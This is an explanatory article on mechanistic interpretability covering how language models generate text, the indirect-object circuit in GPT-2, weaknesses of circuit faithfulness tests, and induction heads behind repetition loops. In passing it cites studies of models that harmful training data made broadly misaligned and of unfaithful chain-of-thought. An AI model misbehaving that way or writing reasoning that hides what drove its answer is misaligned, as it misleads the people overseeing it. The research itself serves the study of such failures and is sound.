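# Circuits in language models and the explanation of behaviour across many generated tokens

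## How a language model generates text and what a circuit is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol. To produce an answer, a program runs the model, picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, hundreds or thousands of times for a long answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what happens inside the network during this process, and they usually explain it in terms of circuits. A circuit is a part of the network, including the connections inside it, that researchers have shown to carry out an identifiable function.

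Most known circuits explain the choice of one token, such as the right name at the end of a sentence or the right form of a verb. But many of the behaviours people want to understand develop over many tokens. They want to know why a model starts repeating itself, how it plans a line of verse, why a long piece of reasoning ends in a wrong answer, and why an agent (a model that acts through software over many steps) goes wrong. Whether circuits for single tokens can together explain such behaviour depends on how generation works, especially on what passes from one step to the next.

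### From text to probabilities

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then go through a stack of layers; GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back into it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Since layers only ever add to it, its value after layer L is a plain sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

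h(L) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(L) + MLP(L)]

Here h(0) is the vector for the token itself, and the other terms are the layers' contributions. Because the terms are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one and see how the output changes.

Attention heads and MLP layers both add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. At every position, it computes three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average the values, applies a linear map to the result, and adds the output to the residual stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the head copies from, and the values determine what information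 it copies. Attention is the only operation that makes the computation at one token depend on another token (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026). An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

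p(token i) = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

If there were only three candidates, with logits 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. One run of the network from text to probabilities is called a forward pass.

### The loop, and what stays fixed in it

Generation repeats two steps:

1. Compute p(next token given the text so far), with a forward pass.
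2. Draw a token from that distribution and append it to the text.

A rollout is one complete continuation produced in this way. All the randomness is in the second step, where a token is drawn. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise by adding a random number to each logit and taking the token with the largest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. Once those random numbers are fixed, the prompt and the network determine the entire rollout.

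Suppose a user gives the ten-token prompt "The museum opened its doors at nine and by noon", counting each word as a token, and the model continues "it was full".

| Forward pass | Positions computed | Earlier positions read | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | none stored yet | "it" (position 11) |
| 2 | 11 | 1 to 10 | "was" (position 12) |
| 3 | 12 | 1 to 11 | "full" (position 13) |

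Nothing at the first ten positions changes when the model adds the new words, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the first layer, the vector at "doors", position 5, can depend only on tokens 1 to 5. In the second layer, it depends on first-layer vectors at positions 1 to 5, which themselves depend only on those five tokens, and the same holds for every later layer. The keys and values at "doors" are the same before and after the model writes "full", so software can store them in a key-value cache and reuse them instead of running the whole text through the network again for each token, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Standard models follow the table, but some designs do not. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) proposes a transformer that updates the keys of earlier tokens as later ones come in, and systems that discard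 cache entries to save memory leave later positions with an incomplete record.

A single forward pass over all thirteen tokens would therefore reproduce, up to rounding error, every internal value and probability that the three separate passes computed. A finished rollout is one forward pass over the final text plus a series of sampling steps.

This lets a researcher lay out the whole pass as one fixed graph, which makes long generations look more tractable than one might expect. But the graph omits the step that selects each generated token. In the pass over the finished text, "it" is an input at position 11, just as "museum" is at position 2. A random draw outside the network selected "it" from the probabilities computed at position 10. Even a perfect account of the pass would therefore explain only why "it" was probable.

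### Two channels from early steps to late ones

The model's computation at "noon" can affect "full" in two ways. First, the keys and values at "noon" stay in the cache, where attention heads at later positions read them. Second, the computation at "noon" shifts the probabilities for the next token, the program draws "it", and "it" becomes input to the computation at later positions. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction in studying attribution, the task of finding which input tokens mattered for an output. A source token may affect a late prediction directly, or indirectly through the tokens generated in between.

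The cache can carry more information than the written token, because it holds keys and values for each position at every layer, while the token is a single choice from the vocabulary. The two channels also lead to different layers, which matters more for long computations. A head in layer 20 reads keys and values that layer 20 computed at earlier positions and passes its result to the layers above, so the cache never carries information from a higher layer to a lower one. The top layer's result at "noon" can reach the bottom layer at the next position only through the token that the program drew. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through the written text at some point.

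In ordinary running, though, the text determines everything in the cache, so if the cache is deleted, the model can recompute the same values from the tokens. The effects of the two channels can be separated only by changing one while holding the other fixed. An experiment in an appendix to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) changed the internal channel in this way. It compared pairs of runs that had diverged but then received the same six tokens, so that the later text could not carry the difference. It copied internal vectors from one run into the other at chosen layers and positions, early enough in the layer for the change to affect later positions. The score was the share of the gap between the two runs' predictions that the copying removed. The best score averaged 1.000, meaning complete removal, for the Qwen, Phi and Llama models tested, with eight prompts for each.

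That is good evidence that a strong internal route exists, but it only weakly indicates where the route is, because the figure is the highest score across all layers. If two runs differ by a single token, copying the vector at that token's position before the first layer is equivalent to swapping the token back, which would give a perfect score by itself.

### What a circuit is

The idea of a circuit comes from research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and described a circuit as a "computational subgraph" made of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that stands for something recognisable, such as a curve at a certain angle. In one of their examples, simple curve detectors feed a more refined detector through strong positive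 weights arranged in the shape of the curve, so one can see from the weights how the refined detector works. They also proposed, as speculation, that networks in general consist of such features and circuits and that similar ones appear across models.

The following year, Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language models, using transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. Attention heads were the natural parts to study in these models. They include induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text.

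The current definition of a circuit is close to the original one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, starts from the graph of a fixed computation, in which the nodes are components or features and the arrows are flows of information. It defines a circuit as a subgraph whose parts jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. Some researchers define the behaviour by a set of similar prompts and look for the smallest group of attention heads and MLP layers that reproduces it. Others take one prompt and trace how finer features lead to the output, which gives an attribution graph for that prompt and token.

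Drawing a subgraph is easy, so a claim to have found a circuit depends mostly on the tests behind it. One simple task in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) is subject-verb agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The paper measures this preference as the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of verbs that do not.

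The crudest test is ablation. Researchers remove a component's contribution, or replace it with an average, and check whether the preference for "are" shrinks. But this also removes all the component's other effects, including those unrelated to singular and plural.

Activation patching is more precise and takes three runs, as *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close brackets, sets out. A clean run uses "The keys on the cabinet". A corrupted run uses "The key on the cabinet". The third run repeats one of these with a component's value taken from the other. If M is the measure of performance, the effect of a component S on the clean prompt is

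effect of S = M(clean run) − M(clean run with S's value from the corrupted run)

A large effect means the model's answer depended on what S carried. Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, putting a clean value into the corrupted run, to see whether that component alone can restore the right answer. Since the prompts differ only in the number of keys, any effect must come from that difference. For the same reason, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses corrupted prompts with the same format and length as the originals, so that the value at position 2 in one prompt has a counterpart at position 2 in the other.

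To test whether a whole subgraph is a faithful circuit, Tigges and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt but give every connection outside the subgraph its value from the corrupted prompt. If the model still prefers "are", the circuit is faithful. The test is demanding because circuits often include less than 5 per cent of a model's connections, and the rest carry information about a single key. The threshold for faithfulness is a matter of choice. Tigges and colleagues required at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance, while *Failure by Interference* required a score of 0.9.

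According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Models have redundant pathways, and parts outside the circuit may handle unusual cases. The components a search finds can depend on the measure and the type of intervention, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes. A faithfulness score therefore applies only to a particular combination of circuit, task, measure and corrupted prompts. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is a different concept, concerning whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects what produced its answer.

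### Holding the text fixed, or letting the model write on

These tests all measure a change at one point in a fixed text. For generated text, a researcher can keep the thirteen tokens about the museum, alter a component and measure how the probabilities shift at each position. Alternatively, the researcher can alter the component and let the model write its own continuation.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives formulas for extending patching to several tokens. They use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, with zero for identical distributions. Let P be the original model, P′ the patched one, and consider a continuation of two tokens. Next-token patching adds up two divergences:

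KL(P, P′) for token 1 given the prompt + KL(P, P′) for token 2 given the prompt and the correct token 1

Both models see the correct text throughout, so computing this comparison exactly takes little compute, and it measures local effects. Joint-token patching instead compares the two models' distributions over whole continuations. Its formula keeps the first term and replaces the second with an average over all the first tokens that the original model might have drawn. For long texts, that average requires approximation.

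Joint-token patching is closer to free generation, but the tokens in its average come from the unpatched model, so the patched model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Removing a component might create a 3 per cent chance of one wrong word, after which the model writes a hundred tokens of nonsense. Both measures would give that component a low score, because removing it barely changes the model's predictions on the original model's text.

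Ravfogel and colleagues edited the stored knowledge of GPT2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They then inferred random numbers that could have produced a given sentence in the original model and reused them in the edited one, so that the edit was the only difference between the two. Across 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6 per cent of the new versions placed it in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details also changed. For example, a sentence in which a Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian did so in 1108. Part of this may be a side effect of the edit or of associations the model already had with Rome, but the researchers also point to a general cause: small differences in token choice accumulate, because each one changes the input to every later step.

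If an intervention has a 2 per cent chance of changing the token drawn at each step, even with the same random numbers, the chance that a 200-token text stays the same is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 2 per cent. After the first difference, the two texts may have the same meaning but different lengths, or they may have different meanings. Position 40 in one text then no longer corresponds to position 40 in the other, so patching position by position, which relies on that correspondence, is no longer meaningful.

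Free-running interventions, in which the model continues generating by itself after a change to its internal state, are still informative, but their results reflect a mixture of causes. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes copying an internal vector from a run with step-by-step reasoning into a run under a different prompt. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, some of these patches led the model to write a full chain of reasoning, and when the vector came from a verb, such cases had a success rate above 60 per cent. The vector clearly had an effect, but the model had also read its own new text before answering, so the success rate combines the vector's direct effect with the effect of that text.

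Researchers have found partial ways around this problem. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* studies models that harmful training data has caused to misbehave broadly. It measures an intervention's effect on an internal direction associated with a trait, such as a persona, rather than on any particular word. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces circuits for selected tokens of a reasoning text and combines them into a graph for each sentence. Both methods can be applied to longer stretches of text, but they lose some detail about what produced the exact wording.

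### Three questions about a generated text

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for confusing why a model produced a particular token with what in the user's prompt led to the output. In the paper's example, a model has written "Le chien est" and continues with "noir". A standard attribution method gives most of the credit for "noir" to the three French words before it. That is a good explanation of why "noir" came next, but a bad explanation of what in the prompt led to the output, because the model wrote those three words itself.

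With chance in the picture, there are three questions to keep apart:

1. Why was this token likely, given the text so far?
2. Why did this rollout go as it did?
3. Why does the model produce the distribution of rollouts that it does?

For the museum text, the first question might be why the model produced "full" after "it was". Ablation and patching on the fixed text can answer that, and a faithful circuit is a strong answer. The second question is why this particular text came to be about a crowded building. Part of the answer is that the program drew "it" at position 11, when "the" or "a" might have led to a sentence about a queue or a thunderstorm. The third question is how often the text would describe a full museum if the model completed the prompt a thousand times, and what in the network sets that proportion. Answering it requires many rollouts, with and without an intervention, or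 resampling from chosen points in a text.

The second and third questions correspond to interventions and counterfactuals, a distinction from the theory of causation that Ravfogel and colleagues apply to language models. An intervention shows what an altered model tends to write. A counterfactual is what a given string would have been if the model had been different but the random draws had stayed the same. Data from interventions cannot determine the counterfactual, because two sampling procedures can give every token identical probabilities under every intervention and still give different results for what would have happened in a particular case. Anyone who explains a single rollout therefore has to say how the program made its random draws, or assume something about it, as they do with the Gumbel method.

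The vast majority of existing circuits address the first question. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* observed in 2025 that almost all of the literature dealt with tasks that have a single-token output. Little had changed by November 2026, when Barez and colleagues wrote that most circuit-discovery methods identify the graph responsible for one specific token, and that behaviours that span many generated tokens remain hard to trace and summarise. They consider this an open challenge and see no fundamental barrier.

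## Choosing the right name: the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

A sensible way to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". John is the subject and Mary the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) identified the circuit that GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, uses for this task. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and the circuit uses 26 of those 144 heads. It has since become the most studied circuit in any language model, so there is unusually good evidence about how much a result like this establishes.

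Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in one-token names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences.

### How the heads pick out "Mary"

The circuit carries out a short algorithm:

1. Find the names in the text: Mary, John, John.
2. Suppress the name that appears twice: John.
3. Copy the remaining name to the output: Mary.

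Seven types of attention head do the work.

| Type of head | Number | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | the word after the first "John" | copies information about "John" onto that word |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | the second "John" | attends to the first "John" and passes on its position |
| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | finds the same position through the word after the first "John" |
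| S-inhibition | 4 | the final "to" | turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | the final "to" | attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output |
| Backup name mover | 8 | the final "to" | copies the name when the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover | 2 | the final "to" | lowers the score of the name it attends to |

At the second "John", the duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the name occurred earlier, and where. The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the final "to", where they change the queries of the name-mover heads. The name-mover heads then attend more to "Mary" than to either "John".

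The S-inhibition heads pass on both the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the effects of the two by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the position information had the larger effect. When they reversed both, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary" before. This is good evidence for step 2, because changing only what these four heads passed on was enough to change the answer.

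When the researchers removed all three name movers, they were surprised to find that the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over the copying. They suggest that the backup heads result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They also speculate that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the penalty for mistakes in training.

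### Path patching

These results use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 15.0 and "John" has a logit of 11.5. The difference is 3.5, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John", since e to the power of 3.5 is about 33. GPT-2 small's average logit difference over the IOI sentences was 3.56.

Ordinary activation patching could show that a head affects this difference, but the change would spread through every later head, so the route would remain unclear. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate a route. To find how much one name mover contributes directly to the output, the procedure is:

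1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". Store every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original again, giving the chosen head its output from the three-name version and holding all the other heads at their original outputs. The MLP layers recompute as usual. Record the final residual stream.
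3. Run the original once more, insert the recorded residual stream at the end, and read off the logits.

The change cannot travel through other heads, because step 2 holds them fixed. If the logits are now 14.1 for "Mary" and 11.9 for "John", the difference has dropped from 3.5 to 2.2, so the direct path contributed 1.3. Patching a negative name mover makes the difference rise instead.

The recorded target can be an internal activation instead of the output. After finding the name movers, the researchers targeted those heads' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. They then targeted the S-inhibition heads' values, working back towards the input.

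The logit difference compares only the tokens for the two names. The right name had an average probability of 49 per cent, so roughly half of the probability went to tokens that were neither name. The circuit explains why GPT-2 gives a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

### Faithful, complete, minimal

Wang and colleagues tested the finished circuit in three ways. To measure faithfulness, they replaced everything outside the circuit, except the MLP layers, with average values from the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

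A faithful circuit can still miss things. If a model has two parallel pathways that each do the whole job, either one is faithful by itself. The completeness test therefore removes the same heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compares the average logit differences F that remain:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This gap should be small for every choice of K. It was small when the researchers chose heads at random or removed a whole type at once. But when they searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one by one, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. Those sets mixed heads of several types and had no obvious interpretation.

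The minimality test checks whether each head is needed. For every head, the researchers found a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the head in question then changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference. This threshold is low, but it does rule out heads that contribute nothing.

They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was about as faithful as the full one, but removing components at random quickly showed that it was incomplete. Measuring faithfulness alone would not have distinguished the two circuits, which matters because later work often reports little else.

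### How much the score depends on the test

Even the 87 per cent depends on seemingly minor choices about how to test the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in different ways. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100 per cent. Using values from single three-name sentences instead of averages lowered it, as did ignoring the token positions at which each head is supposed to act. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

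The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both, so the score is 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gave substantially higher scores, and that scores varied so much between prompts that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual sentences.

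They conclude that the type of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing the outside components' outputs with averages over the three-name sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. Setting the outside components to zero would remove that information, and the circuit would then have to include the parts that make the model expect a name. Both tests are valid, but they test different claims. The problem extends beyond attention heads. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that the results of zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely for the same neurons.

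Averages can also hide inputs on which the circuit does badly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) paired 1,000 IOI sentences with 1,000 corrupted ones and compared the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's. The KL divergence averaged 5.15, with a maximum of 14.64. For a circuit that completes phrases like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, the average was 2.09 and the maximum 5.31. Many of the worst IOI cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The test was harsher than the original, since the corrupted sentences could differ in object and place as well as names and KL divergence counts every token in the vocabulary, but the IOI sentences were still ordinary examples of the task.

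Circuits can also fail to explain a model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines this problem using 60,000 IOI prompts, on which GPT-2 picks the wrong name only 640 times. A circuit that always chose the indirect object would agree with the model on 98.9 per cent of those prompts but explain none of the errors.

### Changing the sentence

If GPT-2 suppresses whichever name is repeated, as the circuit implies, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John hands something over. As predicted, the model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

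But the model still got most of these sentences right, which the three-step algorithm cannot explain. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the original circuit on similar prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* and got a stranger result.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
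| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

On the new prompts, the circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. In the full model, the duplicate-token heads receive information about both repeated names. The circuit includes only their input from the second "John", since that was the only repeated name in the original sentences, and ablation removes the rest. The circuit can therefore suppress only "John", which happens to be the right name to suppress, so its success is an artefact of the ablation.

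A new circuit search on the altered prompts recovered all the original heads, with 92 per cent overlap in connections when "Mary" appeared twice and 85 per cent when she appeared three times. The circuit's components therefore generalise well, but the explanation of what they compute generalises less well.

Tracing single prompts gives a similar result. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) start from one head attending to one token and remove contributions from earlier components until that attention falls below a threshold. The contributions they had to remove are the signals that caused the attention. Repeating this back through the network gives a circuit for that prompt alone. In GPT-2, these circuits fell into clusters that depended on which name came first, while in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the clusters depended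 on the wording. The same heads received different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of finding the right name. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that faithfulness scores for the IOI circuit were consistently higher for one order of names than for the other. The IOI circuit may therefore be an average over several mechanisms that use the same heads.

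### Different circuits for the same behaviour

The search could also have returned a different circuit that passed the same tests. This is known to happen in very small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

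In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in real language models, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task only required copying a target word. Each prompt contained five random words, the target, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, so the correct next word was the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data and added a mixed control condition. For each condition, they drew three fresh sets of prompts and ran an automated search that deletes a connection if the output barely changes without it, which gave 75 circuits across the five models.

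Circuits differed between bands, which could mean that the models process rare and common words separately. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Thus 97 per cent of the benefit transferred; across the five models, the figure ranged from 81 to 97 per cent. The researchers call this pattern phantom specialization because the circuits differ in structure but show no reliable sign of computing different things.

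When the search was repeated within one band, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections in the largest model turned up in all three runs. Yet across the models, circuits did about as well on another run's test prompts as on their own, with average accuracy between 99.0 and 101.7 per cent of the original. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was too unstable to use.

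The test's level of detail affects whether any of this is visible. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections. For the core shared by all conditions in the largest model, keeping every outgoing connection instead raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, which made a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

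This null result is informative only if the test can detect a real difference, so the researchers trained small transformers in which one token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model copied from the text or answered from a memorised table. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The same search and transfer tests then found clearly different circuits, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found broad transfer between word-frequency bands. However, neither the small models nor the replication tested IOI, and the study did not look for specialization at particular token positions or in features within a component, the finer levels at which Franco and colleagues found their differences.

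Structurally different circuits are also not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines how circuits change under different defensible analysis choices, measured what its circuits did and found that they could not replace one another. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected neuron groups in models from three families, and found that alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

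### What stays the same

There is good evidence that the broad algorithm is stable despite this variation. Tigges and colleagues followed IOI circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training on 300 billion tokens. Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the task. Individual heads later lost their roles to others, but the overall algorithm remained, and it was similar in small and large models. However, the negative name movers in GPT-2, which suppress words that have already appeared, lower the score of the correct name, while the corresponding heads in Pythia lower the score of the wrong name and so help.

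These findings are compatible with phantom specialization. A search can return different connections each time even though the model uses the same kinds of heads in the same order. For IOI, I am most confident in the types of head and their order, less confident in the exact list of heads, and least confident in the exact list of connections.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) proposes that an answer token processed by itself reveals the circuit that would produce it. The method runs "Mary" and "Bob" through the model separately, takes the difference between the resulting vectors, and scores each component by how far its response to the full prompt points in that direction. It needs neither patching nor the gradients that many automated searches use to estimate each connection's importance. On an IOI prompt in GPT-2, it picked out the same important heads in layers 9 to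 11 as a gradient-based search, and it performed comparably on standard tasks across four model families.

That is a useful shortcut, but it does not establish their stronger hypothesis, that a component belongs to the circuit if and only if the isolated answer tokens activate it differently. Name movers copy names to the output, so their outputs should align with the difference between two names. The harder part of IOI happens earlier, at the second "John", where heads detect the repetition. Saurez and colleagues simplified their method by considering only the final token position and ignoring indirect effects from earlier ones, so the evidence is weakest for repetition detection, the step that makes the circuit interesting.

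### Explaining circuits automatically

Software can now find candidate circuits quickly, but working out what each part does still takes people a long time. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether AI agents could do this work. Their benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 labelled components, taken from small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the correct explanations are known. For each component, an agent inspects its activity, proposes a role, writes code to test the proposal by intervening on the model, and tries again if the test refutes it.

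Of the four models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the right general role most often, for 79 per cent of components. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at stating what the whole circuit did, with 83 per cent correct. Detailed descriptions were harder, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually began with sensible hypotheses but failed later because their tests were incomplete, their code did not run or they left questions unresolved. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52 per cent of its code runs succeeded.

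The circuits in the benchmark average fewer than two components, while the IOI circuit has 26 heads. In a more realistic trial, on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components. These results are encouraging for models from early 2026, and later models may well do better. But an agent that cannot reliably test its own explanations still needs someone to check them.

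Khan and colleagues left IOI, the most thoroughly explained circuit, out of the benchmark because a model may remember the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) supports this concern. When asked about the circuit, GPT-5 described the name movers and S-inhibition heads and listed induction heads by number. It also attributed the work to Anthropic, although most of its authors were at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

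### One word, and then the next

The IOI experiments explain why one output token was likely given the text so far, and more narrowly why "Mary" was more likely than "John", in sentences built to a fixed pattern. Because GPT-2's output is never fed back in as input, the experiments cannot show why a particular rollout went as it did, or how often the model's stories would have John give Mary the drink.

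This restriction made the circuit tractable, but one generated word is enough to leave the conditions under which researchers established it. About half the time, ordinary sampling would produce something other than the right name, and the circuit does not cover what follows. Even if the model produces "Mary", the text now contains both names twice. If the story then continues "Then John said to", step 2 no longer has a single repeated name to suppress, and the difficulty is much the same as in the altered prompts of Nainani and colleagues.

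## Copying that turns into a loop: induction heads and repetition

The induction heads that help the IOI circuit detect the second "John" are better known for continuing sequences that appeared earlier in the text. During generation, each copied token can lead the model to copy the next one, and sometimes the model repeats the same sentence until it reaches its length limit. Repetition is therefore a good test of whether a circuit found in one forward pass can explain a long text.

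### Two heads that continue a pattern

Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. An induction circuit predicts C using two attention heads in different layers:

1. At every position, a previous-token head copies in information about the token before. The residual stream at C (position 3) now records that this token is C and that B came before it.
2. At the second B (position 5), an induction head in a later layer looks for positions whose previous token was B. Its query matches the key at position 3, so it attends there.
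3. The induction head copies the value from position 3, which identifies C, and this raises the logit of C.

The circuit needs two layers because the induction head's keys depend on the previous-token head's output. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that one-layer models never develop induction heads. When they changed the architecture so that each key also included part of the previous token's key, one-layer models learned to use earlier text as larger models do.

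"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. During the second occurrence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token in the first occurrence, and it must raise that token's logit. The sequence is random so that the model cannot have learned it in training.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The models also became worse at predicting departures from a pattern. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and the models gave "Potter" a lower probability after induction heads appeared than before.

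Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced this use of earlier text, and almost eliminated it in those without MLP layers. The researchers had no ablations for large models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational.

### When a phrase keeps itself going

Once the model has written C, the text is A B C A B C. The induction head then attends to the A that followed the first C and promotes A, then B and C in the same way. Each repetition adds another copy of the sequence for the head to match.

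A simplified calculation shows why extra copies can help. Suppose the text starts with 1,000 unrelated tokens, the phrase is ten tokens long, and a head weights each matching position 500 times as heavily as any other position. With one earlier copy, the match receives about 33 per cent of the head's attention. The matches together receive 82 per cent with ten copies and 96 per cent with a hundred. However, when Saanum (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times, one induction head preferred the latest copy and another attended to all the copies about equally. Only heads that spread their attention would gain from extra copies in this way.

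Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on English and Chinese sentences, list items and lines of code repeated up to 200 times. The probability that a model would continue the repetition rose with the number of repeats, often to near certainty. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) shows the same rise for the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place."

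Long rollouts are usually hard to predict because the text could continue in many ways. During a loop, though, each next token is known in advance, so one forward pass over the repeated phrase gives every probability needed to estimate how long the loop will last.

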